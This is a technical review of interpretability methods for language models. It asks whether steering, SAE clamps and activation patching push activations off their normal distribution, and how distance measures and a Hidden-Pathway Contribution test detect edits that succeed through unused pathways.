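Exact reachability is therefore not much use for comparing edits. Every edit passes if the input can be any set of vectors, but almost all fail once it has to be a real prompt. Prompts produce a countable set of isolated points, so a random push of one billionth of a unit is enough to miss them all. Zeroing a feature whose coefficient is 0.1 would ordinarily miss them too, so the theorem gives no reason to rank a clamp to −20 below zero ablation.

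Finite precision complicates this slightly, because computers can round two different activations to the same value. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons across six models and found no pair of prompts whose activations were within $10^{-6}$ of each other. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tests coarser rounding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At full precision, it reports near-collisions only in early layers and at the loosest tolerance, $10^{-2}$. With 4-bit activations, near-collisions persist at every depth and become much more common in the last third of the layers. Mishra and colleagues do not cover rounding in their proofs, although a 4-bit version of their Llama model gave the same result in their experiments. They leave open how close steered activations come to ordinary ones, which could distinguish a mild edit from a severe one.

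### How common edits leave the normal region

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied closeness with both a proof and measurements. The proof concerns coordinate patching, in which an experimenter replaces some coordinates of one activation with the corresponding coordinates of another. Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one of them is at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

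$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

The patched point is about 41 per cent further out than any ordinary activation, although each of its coordinates came from one.

Nearly every other shape has the same problem as the disc. Repeated patching can assemble any combination of coordinate values that occur separately, so it always stays inside a region only if the region already contains all those combinations. The only convex regions that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The proof does not establish how often patching leaves the region. For two points drawn uniformly and independently from the disc, the probability works out to a little under 10 per cent.

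Changing one feature coefficient, like patching one coordinate, can create a combination of values that doesn't normally occur in the model. This applies to zero ablation as well as to negative clamps. For example, zero is a normal value for a natural-selection feature, and high values are normal for features about mutation and fitness, but the model may never produce those values together.

For the measurements, Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models from the Llama family:

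- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations. They tested it on 100 contexts at four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with ordinary activations.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a change of coordinates in which a few coordinates carry one variable, then swaps those coordinates between inputs. They compared 1,000 edited activations with ordinary ones.

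All three methods shifted activations by more than samples of ordinary activations differ from one another. The SAE result is relevant to methods that replace the whole activation with a reconstruction, such as Hatua and colleagues' unlearning method. It provides little evidence about Templeton and colleagues' clamping method, which adds the reconstruction error back.

A shift does not make an experiment wrong, as Grant and colleagues stress. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, also found that distance is a poor way to identify which successful edits are misleading. But without measuring the shift, researchers can only guess how severe the edit was.

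### What the common measures capture

The simplest measure is the length of the edit divided by the length of a typical activation. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to repair steered activations, sets steering strengths this way and reports that the steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. A ratio that large is a clear warning that the edited activation is abnormal, but a small ratio is weaker evidence that it is normal, because activations can share a large component that hardly varies. If an activation has length 100 and a constant component accounts for 95 of it, the perpendicular remainder has length 31. An edit of length 30 is only 30 per cent as long as the activation, but it is nearly as long as the part that distinguishes this input from others. Subtracting the average activation first fixes this,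 but the ratio still doesn't account for the edit's direction.

For a clamp, one can measure the edit along the feature's own direction $d$ by computing the projection $d \cdot h$ for many ordinary tokens and finding the percentile at which the edited projection falls. Because ordinary projections can themselves be negative, the percentile is more informative than the sign: it shows whether ordinary projections are ever as negative as the edited one. Once the edit passes the lowest observed value, the percentile stays at zero, so the number of standard deviations from the mean, which keeps growing, is more useful.

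One of the methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) moves an activation to a target projection, set as a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean for the desired behaviour. The mean and standard deviation come from activations averaged over whole responses, but the method edits single tokens. Averaged activations vary less than single-token ones, so comparing a single token with them tends to make it look more unusual than it is. A reference for judging a clamp should therefore consist of single-token activations.

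A projection takes no account of whether the new value fits the rest of the activation. The Mahalanobis distance does, by measuring distance relative to how much ordinary activations vary in each direction:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

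Take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$ are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 2.12, and no single coordinate is more than 1.5 standard deviations out. Along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, the variance is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. Along the other diagonal, where one rises as the other falls, it is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The two Mahalanobis distances are therefore

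$$\frac{2.12}{\sqrt{1.9}} \approx 1.54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.12}{\sqrt{0.1}} \approx 6.71.$$

If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, about 31 per cent of ordinary points lie further out than the first point, and about one in six billion lies further out than the second.

Suppose the first coordinate is the projection onto one feature's direction and the second is the projection onto a related feature's direction, and we edit only the first, leaving the second at 1.5.

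| First coordinate | Its percentile on its own | Mahalanobis distance of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (unedited) | 93 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 50 | 3.44 |
| −1.5 | 7 | 6.71 |
| −3 | 0.1 | 10.09 |

Moving the coordinate to 0 makes it average by itself, but already puts the pair further out than about 99.7 per cent of ordinary points. Each step downwards increases this distance, so it can be used to rank the edits by how abnormal they make the pair, which the theorem about prompts does not do.

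In a real model the Mahalanobis distance is harder to use. Estimating $\Sigma$ in thousands of dimensions takes many activations, and directions with almost no measured variance can dominate the distance. Liu and Chen keep the 200 directions in which ordinary activations vary most, called principal components, and add a term for whatever lies outside them, scaled by the smallest variance among the 200. The directions they leave out vary even less, so this understates how unusual a movement along them is. Distances are also larger in 200 dimensions, where an ordinary activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about 14 and a value of 6.71 would be unusually small. The formula also treats ordinary activations as one cloud around a single centre. If they form two separate clusters, a point in the empty space between them can have a small distance.

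Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of normal activations. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) collects a bank of activations from normal runs and scores a new one by its average distance to the $k$ closest entries. It sets the threshold so that only a small, fixed share of the bank's own scores exceed it. When scoring the bank, one has to compare each activation only with the others, because otherwise its closest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero.

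This score can change little after a large edit, because in a high-dimensional space even ordinary activations may be far from their nearest neighbours. Suppose an activation is 50 units from its nearest neighbour and a clamp moves it 20 units at a right angle to the line between them. Its distance from that neighbour becomes $\sqrt{50^2 + 20^2} \approx 54$, a rise of only 8 per cent. The score also depends on the size and contents of the bank. If the bank contains the unedited activation, the distance to the closest entry cannot exceed the length of the edit.

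The local-PCA residual measures only how far an edit moves an activation off the surface on which nearby ordinary activations lie. Grant and colleagues fit a flat approximation to the neighbourhood, keeping the directions that account for 95 per cent of its variance, and measure the edited activation's distance from it. Liu and Chen use 30 neighbours. Thirty points span at most 29 directions around their average, so in a space of thousands of dimensions an ordinary activation may also have a sizeable residual. The flat approximation extends indefinitely, so an edit along it can go far beyond any real activation while the residual stays near zero.

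The measures so far score one activation at a time. Earth mover's distance compares two whole sets, and is the main measure behind Grant and colleagues' results. For sets of equal size, it pairs each ordinary activation with an edited one so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)} \rVert,$$

where $\pi$ is the pairing, $h_i$ are the ordinary activations and $\hat h_i$ the edited ones. In practice they use a fast approximation. Two samples of ordinary activations will also differ somewhat, which is why they compare each shift with an ordinary baseline.

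Earth mover's distance is an average, so it suits edits that affect every token. A clamp that moves one token in a hundred by 30 units changes the distance by at most 0.3. An average loss over web text has the same weakness. For sparse clamps, it makes more sense to compare only the tokens that the clamp changes. Grant and colleagues noticed that the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance was not necessarily the one where the two sets looked most alike in a plot. A plot of two principal components omits most of the space, so neither the distance nor the plot is obviously more reliable.

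No single score can show how far a clamp to −20 moves an activation from normal ones. A sensible minimum would be to compute the projection percentile and one measure that accounts for combinations of values, using the same tokens before the edit, after zero ablation and after the clamp. Scores from ordinary activations outside the reference set would give the baseline. If the scores stay within the ordinary range after zero ablation but not after the clamp, the extra 20 units caused the departure.

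### Whether the activation fits its context

An activation can pass every test above and still be abnormal for the context it is placed in. Suppose an experimenter swaps the activations of two tokens, one from a biology lecture and one from a recipe. Each is an activation that a real prompt produces, so its distance from the nearest ordinary activation is zero, and the earth mover's distance over the whole set is also zero. But in the recipe, later layers will combine the biology activation with information from other tokens about butter and flour, and the model may never have processed that combination before.

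A fixed context allows far fewer activations than ordinary text in general. If the earlier tokens are fixed, an unedited model can produce only one activation per vocabulary token at the next position. According to the theorem about purpose-built steering vectors, even an edited activation that exactly matches a normal one at one position will almost surely not match at later positions, because the histories differ.

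One can't run a distance measure on such a small and scattered set, but one can choose more relevant activations to compare against. Grant and colleagues call an edited activation divergent when it lies outside the ordinary activations for the class that the edit is meant to produce. For example, an edit meant to turn a singular noun into a plural should produce an activation close to those of plural nouns, not just to activations from any text. In their measurements, they also pair each edited activation with an ordinary one that it was meant to approximate.

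The right normal activations to compare with are less obvious when an edit removes a concept. In Farrell and colleagues' question about antibiotic resistance, feature 9163 was active mainly on the words of the correct option. One could compare the clamped activations with those from web text, other biology questions, or multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects. Web text is the easiest test to pass because it produces so many kinds of activation. Multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects come closer to the edit's goal, which is a model reading an answer option without the concept of natural selection. But they also differ from the original question in many other ways, so some distance would remain even after a perfect removal.

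A narrower reference also leaves less data. Farrell and colleagues' filter kept 172 biology questions for gemma-2b-it, so taking one activation from each gives 172 points in a space of about two thousand dimensions. That is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, which would have no measured variance in most directions. Nearest-neighbour distances and the projection on $d$ would still work, so a researcher could use the narrow reference for these and the broad one for the Mahalanobis distance.

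## How an edit can give the expected answer through an unused pathway

Whether an edited activation gives good evidence depends on how the rest of the network responds to it, which distance measures do not capture. If later layers do not respond to whatever is unusual about the activation, it can give good evidence even when it is far from every ordinary one. But even a fairly close activation can give poor evidence if its small unusual part switches on something that ordinary text leaves off.

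### When an unusual activation makes no difference

The simplest harmless edit is one that the next layer cannot detect. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a change for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. All such changes together form the null-space of $W$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to everything between the edited layer and the output. Writing $\psi$ for that whole computation and $X$ for a set of activations, they define the behavioural null-space as

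$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}.$$

An edit can add any vector from this set, however long, without changing the output.

Whether such an edit is harmless still depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, and an edit raises the first by 5 and lowers the second by 5. The sum is the same, so the edit does not affect a claim about the unit's output. But a researcher who measures how much the first input contributes to the sum will get an answer that is wrong by 5. Similarly, an edit can disturb an intermediate layer without changing the output, because later layers undo the disturbance. Claims about the output are then unaffected, but measurements at the intermediate layer are misleading. For this reason, Grant and colleagues doubt that any list of harmless edits could hold for every claim.

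They also describe a direction that affects the output only through its sign. Suppose the coordinate along it is usually about 4 when some other feature is strong and about 1 when that feature is weak. Setting the coordinate to 1 when the other feature is strong creates a combination that never occurs, but the output stays the same because both values are positive. This argument doesn't show that clamping the coordinate from 10 to −20 is harmless, because that changes the sign.

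It is less clear how many directions have little effect on a real language model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many do. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards traits such as formality, then added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each steering vector. This made little difference to how classifiers scored the text. The average effect size was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are commonly considered negligible. But even if almost every vector of length one has little effect, a vector of length 20 could still have a large one. The paper's mathematical argument also treats the network as linear, which is reasonable only for small edits. In Llama, two sentiment vectors pointing partly against each other (cosine −0.54) also gave similar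 scores, which would be surprising if both steered strongly, but not if neither had much effect.

Later layers might also shrink an unusual change instead of ignoring it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes natural activations as lying in separate basins, and predicts that successive layers pull a steered activation back into one of them. Steering would then work by moving the activation into a different basin. The activation could look normal a few layers later, so measuring its distance from natural activations there might reveal little about the original edit.

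### A circuit small enough to check by hand

Edits outside the behavioural null-space can change the output in the predicted way for an unexpected reason. Grant and colleagues use the term hidden pathway for a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but becomes active under an edit and affects the output. In their example, four numbers feed three ReLU units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
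u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two ordinary activations, labeled A1, A2, B1 and B2 in the table. The edit, like most steering vectors, is a difference of means. The mean activation is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ for class A and $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$ for class B, so the edit from B to A adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

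| Activation | Four numbers | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce class A, as predicted. With B1, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is zero for all four ordinary activations. This is a wrong-mechanism success, meaning an edit that gives the predicted answer only because of a hidden pathway.

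With B2, the score comes from the first unit, which A1 also uses, and the third unit stays at zero. Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the edit crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-manifold circuit is therefore true only of B1. The edited B2 gives the three units the same values as A1 does, so everything after them runs as it does on an ordinary input. The edited activation is still unusual, because 0.25 of the 0.75 that the first unit receives before the bias comes from the fourth number, which is zero in both A1 and A2. The edit is therefore good evidence that the first unit can produce class A, but poor evidence about which inputs normally drive that unit.

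The hidden pathway in B1 also shows how a negative clamp could go wrong. The edit subtracts 0.5 from the fourth number, which is already zero in B1, and so makes it negative, which no ordinary input does. The third unit has a weight of −1 on this number, so a negative value raises the unit's input, which ordinary values can only lower. If the edit stopped the fourth number at zero, B1 would become $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and its score would be zero. In a language model, a large negative coefficient on a feature could likewise activate any later unit that the feature normally inhibits.

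Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the convex hull of class A, the smallest convex region that contains the class's ordinary activations. Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2, and both edited activations project to its midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. The score there is zero, so neither edit produces class A any longer. They take this to confirm that the departure from normal activations caused the original effect.

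But the network does not assign the midpoint to class A, even though it is class A's average. Every point on the segment has the form $(t, 1-t, 1, 0)$. The first unit is active when $t$ is above 0.5 and the second when $t$ is below 0.5, so the midpoint is the only point on the segment with a score of zero. Projection would therefore have cancelled the effect whether or not a hidden pathway was involved, and B2 did not involve one. The hull also contains mixtures that the model never produces, so an activation inside it need not be normal. Their other suggestion, comparing which ReLU units are active, works better here. It would flag B1, because the third unit switches on, and pass B2, because its pattern matches A1's.

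### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A hidden pathway can also affect outputs that the experiment never tests. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and illustrate it by adding a third class, C, and a number $c$ that represents the context. The three scores become

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1,$$

and the highest score wins, with ties between A and B going to A. For the edited B1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $c - 0.5$. When $c$ is zero, the answer is A and the edit looks successful. Once $c$ exceeds 0.75, the answer becomes C.

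The unedited activations give C only at a much larger $c$. The threshold is 1.25 for A1, B1 and B2, and 1.5 for A2. The paper puts the natural threshold at 1, which is too low. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited B1 gives an answer that no ordinary activation would give in the same context. The edited B2 behaves exactly like A1 throughout.

Ruling out such changes completely would require testing every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend testing a range of contexts and reporting any departure outside the null-space. By that standard, Farrell and colleagues' side-effect tests for the biology clamps were limited, since they used questions on four unrelated subjects and a sample of web text.

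### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already reported a hidden pathway in a real language model. They studied subspace patching, which changes an activation's projection onto a direction to the value it has on another input. The patched direction can be the sum of two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that activations differ along it between the inputs but it lies in the null-space of the later computation. The other is dormant, meaning that activations hardly vary along it between inputs but moving them along it would change the output. The difference along the disconnected direction then makes the patch move the activation along the dormant direction too, which changes the output.

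They demonstrate this with a toy network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. Suppose the network is running on 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the third value gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output is the same, but it now depends on the second hidden value being 2, when ordinary inputs always make it zero.

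For a real case, they used GPT-2 Small and sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to someone. The model completes them with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP (the feed-forward part of the layer) lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Distributed alignment search (DAS) nevertheless found a direction in the MLP that appeared to carry the position signal.

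Makelov and colleagues compared it with a direction found with DAS in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 per cent, the model would on average have no preference.

| What they patched | In the layer-8 MLP (%) | In the residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
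| The entire activation | −8 | 123.6 |

For the residual stream, the null-space is the part that three important later heads cannot read. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, even though patching that part alone does nothing. Patching the entire MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction gives an illusion of interpretability and that the residual-stream direction is faithful.

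Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Real inputs vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can easily have a part in the null-space. They apply the test to the toy network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. Removing the null-space part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along this shortened vector moves the output to 1.8, only a fifth of the intended change, so the faithful direction counts as illusory by this test.

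The result depends on keeping the vector short. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The test still fails because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling and 2.6 without it. The toy output depends on the hidden values only through the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, so any direction that affects the output becomes this one when its null-space part is removed. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions and does not reduce to a single direction in this way. The example therefore shows that a null-space part is not enough to prove an illusion, but it does not overturn the GPT-2 result.

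Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a null result. The unedited model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. The patch reduces the log-odds by 46.7 per cent, which lowers the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, so the effect is considerable but seldom changes the answer. Wu and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other fact's answer.

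The MLP might also contain two position signals that normally cancel, so patching one direction would reveal half of a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and show that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. The best evidence against cancellation is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful patch does not show that the layer has learned to carry their positions. Wu and colleagues also place the signal in the residual stream, where their patches reached 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 4 per cent in the MLP. The two groups therefore largely agree on where the signal is and disagree mainly over what to call the MLP result. The −8 per cent result for the entire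 MLP activation is the most direct evidence that the model does not normally rely on this layer for the position of names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general reason to compare the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the entire activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one direction gives 46.7 per cent and the whole MLP gives −8, the rest must contribute about −55. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole because the rest has the opposite effect, so a larger effect does not show that the part isolates the concept. They found that the excess comes largely from training objectives that reward bigger effects, and that giving DAS the network's natural effect as its target removed most of the excess. Selecting SAE features by whether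 a clamp changes the answer, as Farrell and colleagues did for one model, could introduce a similar bias even though nobody trains the features' directions to change the answer.

### When both directions are in normal use

Makelov and colleagues advise patching the residual stream, because every later update at a token position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also looks for nearly independent subspaces, so that combining values from different inputs is less likely to create an abnormal state. However, working in the residual stream is not enough by itself.

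In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found misleading patches that do not rely on a dormant direction. These patches combine two directions that the model normally uses for unrelated purposes. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. In Pythia-1B, they trained a patch that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model has no reason to follow it. The patch needed a slightly more flexible change of coordinates than standard DAS, which had some effect but could not link the two directions consistently.

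A second test used addition in Llama-3.1-8B. In 27 plus 64, the ones digits produce a carry. Patching in "no carry" from 18 plus 11 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as expected if the model stored the carry at that point. But deleting the two dimensions that the patch used lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model evidently did not need those two dimensions to add, although Sutter and colleagues note that it may have compensated for their loss.

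Such a patch can produce an activation that normally occurs in the model, but not for that input. Checking for newly active units might then find nothing, and a distance measure could reveal the problem only if it compared the patched activation with activations from the same context.

### Controlling a model and explaining it

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a neural network. Its standard test swaps internal values between runs on different inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that an algorithm that passes this test gives researchers a way to control the network, but that being able to control a network does not show how it reasons. Steering can push activations off the distribution that inputs produce, and can act on a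 value that is the same for every input. In the toy network, for example, the second hidden value is always zero, so swapping it between inputs changes nothing, but steering it can produce any output.

Several of the same researchers co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, so they defend patches that use the null-space, but they do not defend steering in general. The carry example also shows that passing a swap test is not enough, at least when the experimenter has trained the direction to pass it.

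By this distinction, a negative clamp is steering. No input gives an SAE feature a coefficient of −20, so swapping coefficients between inputs cannot produce one. Swapping in the coefficient from a text where the feature is inactive sets it to zero, which is the same as zero ablation. Farrell and colleagues' clamp changed the model's answer where zero ablation did not, so the result is mainly evidence that the clamp can control the answer, rather than that the model normally used the feature to reach it.

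## Detecting success by the wrong mechanism

In Grant and colleagues' three-unit circuit, a short table is enough to show which edit works through the hidden pathway. A language model has far too many units for such a table, and nobody knows in advance which of its pathways ordinary inputs leave unused. Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise a harmful departure in a real model. Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into language models, so they knew which successful edits depended on those pathways.

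### Pathways that can be switched off

The experiments use GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each edit changes the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and is meant to produce the answer that belongs to another prompt, such as one about a queen. The edit succeeds if the model then gives that answer a higher probability than the other.

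A planted unit takes its input from a later layer, at the last token, and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the normalised input to that layer's MLP and $u$ is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the largest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, and the model answers them as before. An edit switches the unit on only if it pushes $x$ further along $u$ than any benchmark prompt does.

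Each modified model contains 24 such units. Half use directions along which ordinary inputs vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by going too far in a normal direction. The other half use directions along which ordinary inputs hardly vary. The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

- **Silent** pathways are new units that act directly on the model's output.
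- **Hijack** pathways add their signal to one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the signal over 64 such neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and cap each one, so that no neuron leaves the range it normally covers. Only the combination of values is abnormal.

Liu and Chen label an edit by comparing its result with the pathways on and off. If the edit gives the intended answer only when the pathways are on, it is a wrong-mechanism success. The study covers 1,405,500 edits, but some are on unmodified models and so have no such label.

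The edits include replacing the whole activation with one from the other prompt, and several versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns which direction to patch. The closest to a negative clamp are the mean-difference edits,

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_s - \mu_t),$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\mu_s$ are the average activations for the current answer and the intended one. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit moves the activation by the average difference between the two. Liu and Chen drew $\alpha$ from as low as 0 to as high as 5, so many edits went well past that point.

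### Why distance can point the wrong way

Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

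Nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual, both measured at the edited site, had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and never above 0.62 on either task. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the models and tasks, for successful edits only. The two Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) rows are for Liu and Chen's own test, which examines the later layers.

| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
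|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance at the edited site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA residual at the edited site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the edited site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Distance from normal activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, fairly ordinary change tip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Suppose three wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 6, 7 and 12, and three genuine successes have distances of 10, 11 and 13. The wrong-mechanism success has the larger distance in only two of the nine possible pairs (12 against 10, and 12 against 11). The AUROC is therefore $2/9 \approx 0.22$, even though all six activations may be abnormal.

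The result depends on looking only at successful edits. Over all edits, including failures, nearest-neighbour distance is better than chance at identifying those in which the planted pathways supply more than half of the model's preference for its answer, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.84. Large edits activate more hidden pathways. But short edits that activate none usually fail, so limiting the comparison to successes removes them, and the genuine edits that remain tend to be long. Distance does worst on successful edits, which are the ones researchers mostly interpret.

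In medical testing, an AUROC well below 0.5 often means that someone has the direction of the test backwards, and *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* advises reversing it. Reversing the distance here would turn 0.21 into 0.79, but it wouldn't help on the agreement task in the two Pythia models. The scores there are between 0.47 and 0.62, so the reversed measure would be no better than chance and sometimes worse. Without planted pathways, a researcher would also have no labels to show which direction was right.

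Some software already relies on site distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It then labels the patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise. A patch that reverses the model's answer will normally pass the effect-size threshold whether or not its mechanism is genuine, so only the distance can separate the two cases. Unless the library rescales the distance for the number of dimensions, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every activation, even ordinary ones.

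Distance measures also flag harmless edits. In a small artificial classifier, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the edits that depended on a planted pathway. At those thresholds, the site distances also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of edits that lay entirely in the null-space and could not affect the output, while Liu and Chen's own test flagged none of them.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

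HPC measures how much of an edit's effect disappears when the later neurons have to stay within their normal ranges. It needs ordinary prompts but no labels.

To prepare, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, they record the range of each later MLP neuron's activation at the last token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. An edit that changes "he" to "she" should leave the later layers in a state typical of prompts that produce "she", so those prompts provide the relevant ranges.

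The experimenter then runs the edit and notes the answer. A second run applies the same edit but moves any later neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value. This happens layer by layer, so each layer receives input that already reflects the earlier corrections. If $m$ is the model's preference for its answer in the first run, $m'$ its preference for that same answer in the second, and $M$ the median preference on ordinary prompts, then

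$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; m - m')}{M}.$$

Preference here means the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the two answers. Suppose $M = 5$ and the edit gives $m = 4$. If the preference falls to $-1$ in the second run, the answer has reversed and HPC is $5/5 = 1$. If it falls only to 3.5, HPC is 0.1 and nearly all of the effect remains. An edit in the behavioural null-space has an HPC of zero because it leaves later activity unchanged.

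Measuring the lost preference matters because unusual activity does not always affect the answer. A measure that skips the second run and only checks how far the later layers are from normal had an AUROC as low as 0.57 on pathways where HPC never fell below 0.82. Correcting only the neurons that are normally inactive also works badly, scoring 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, because these act through neurons that ordinary text uses all the time.

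The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 partly result from the design. A silent unit's normal range is zero, so holding it in that range switches it off, which is almost what Liu and Chen do to obtain the true label. They therefore treat the silent, hijack and distributed families as a sanity check, and the in-range family as the informative test. On in-range pathways, HPC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it was near chance on gender (0.54) but reached 0.94 on agreement.

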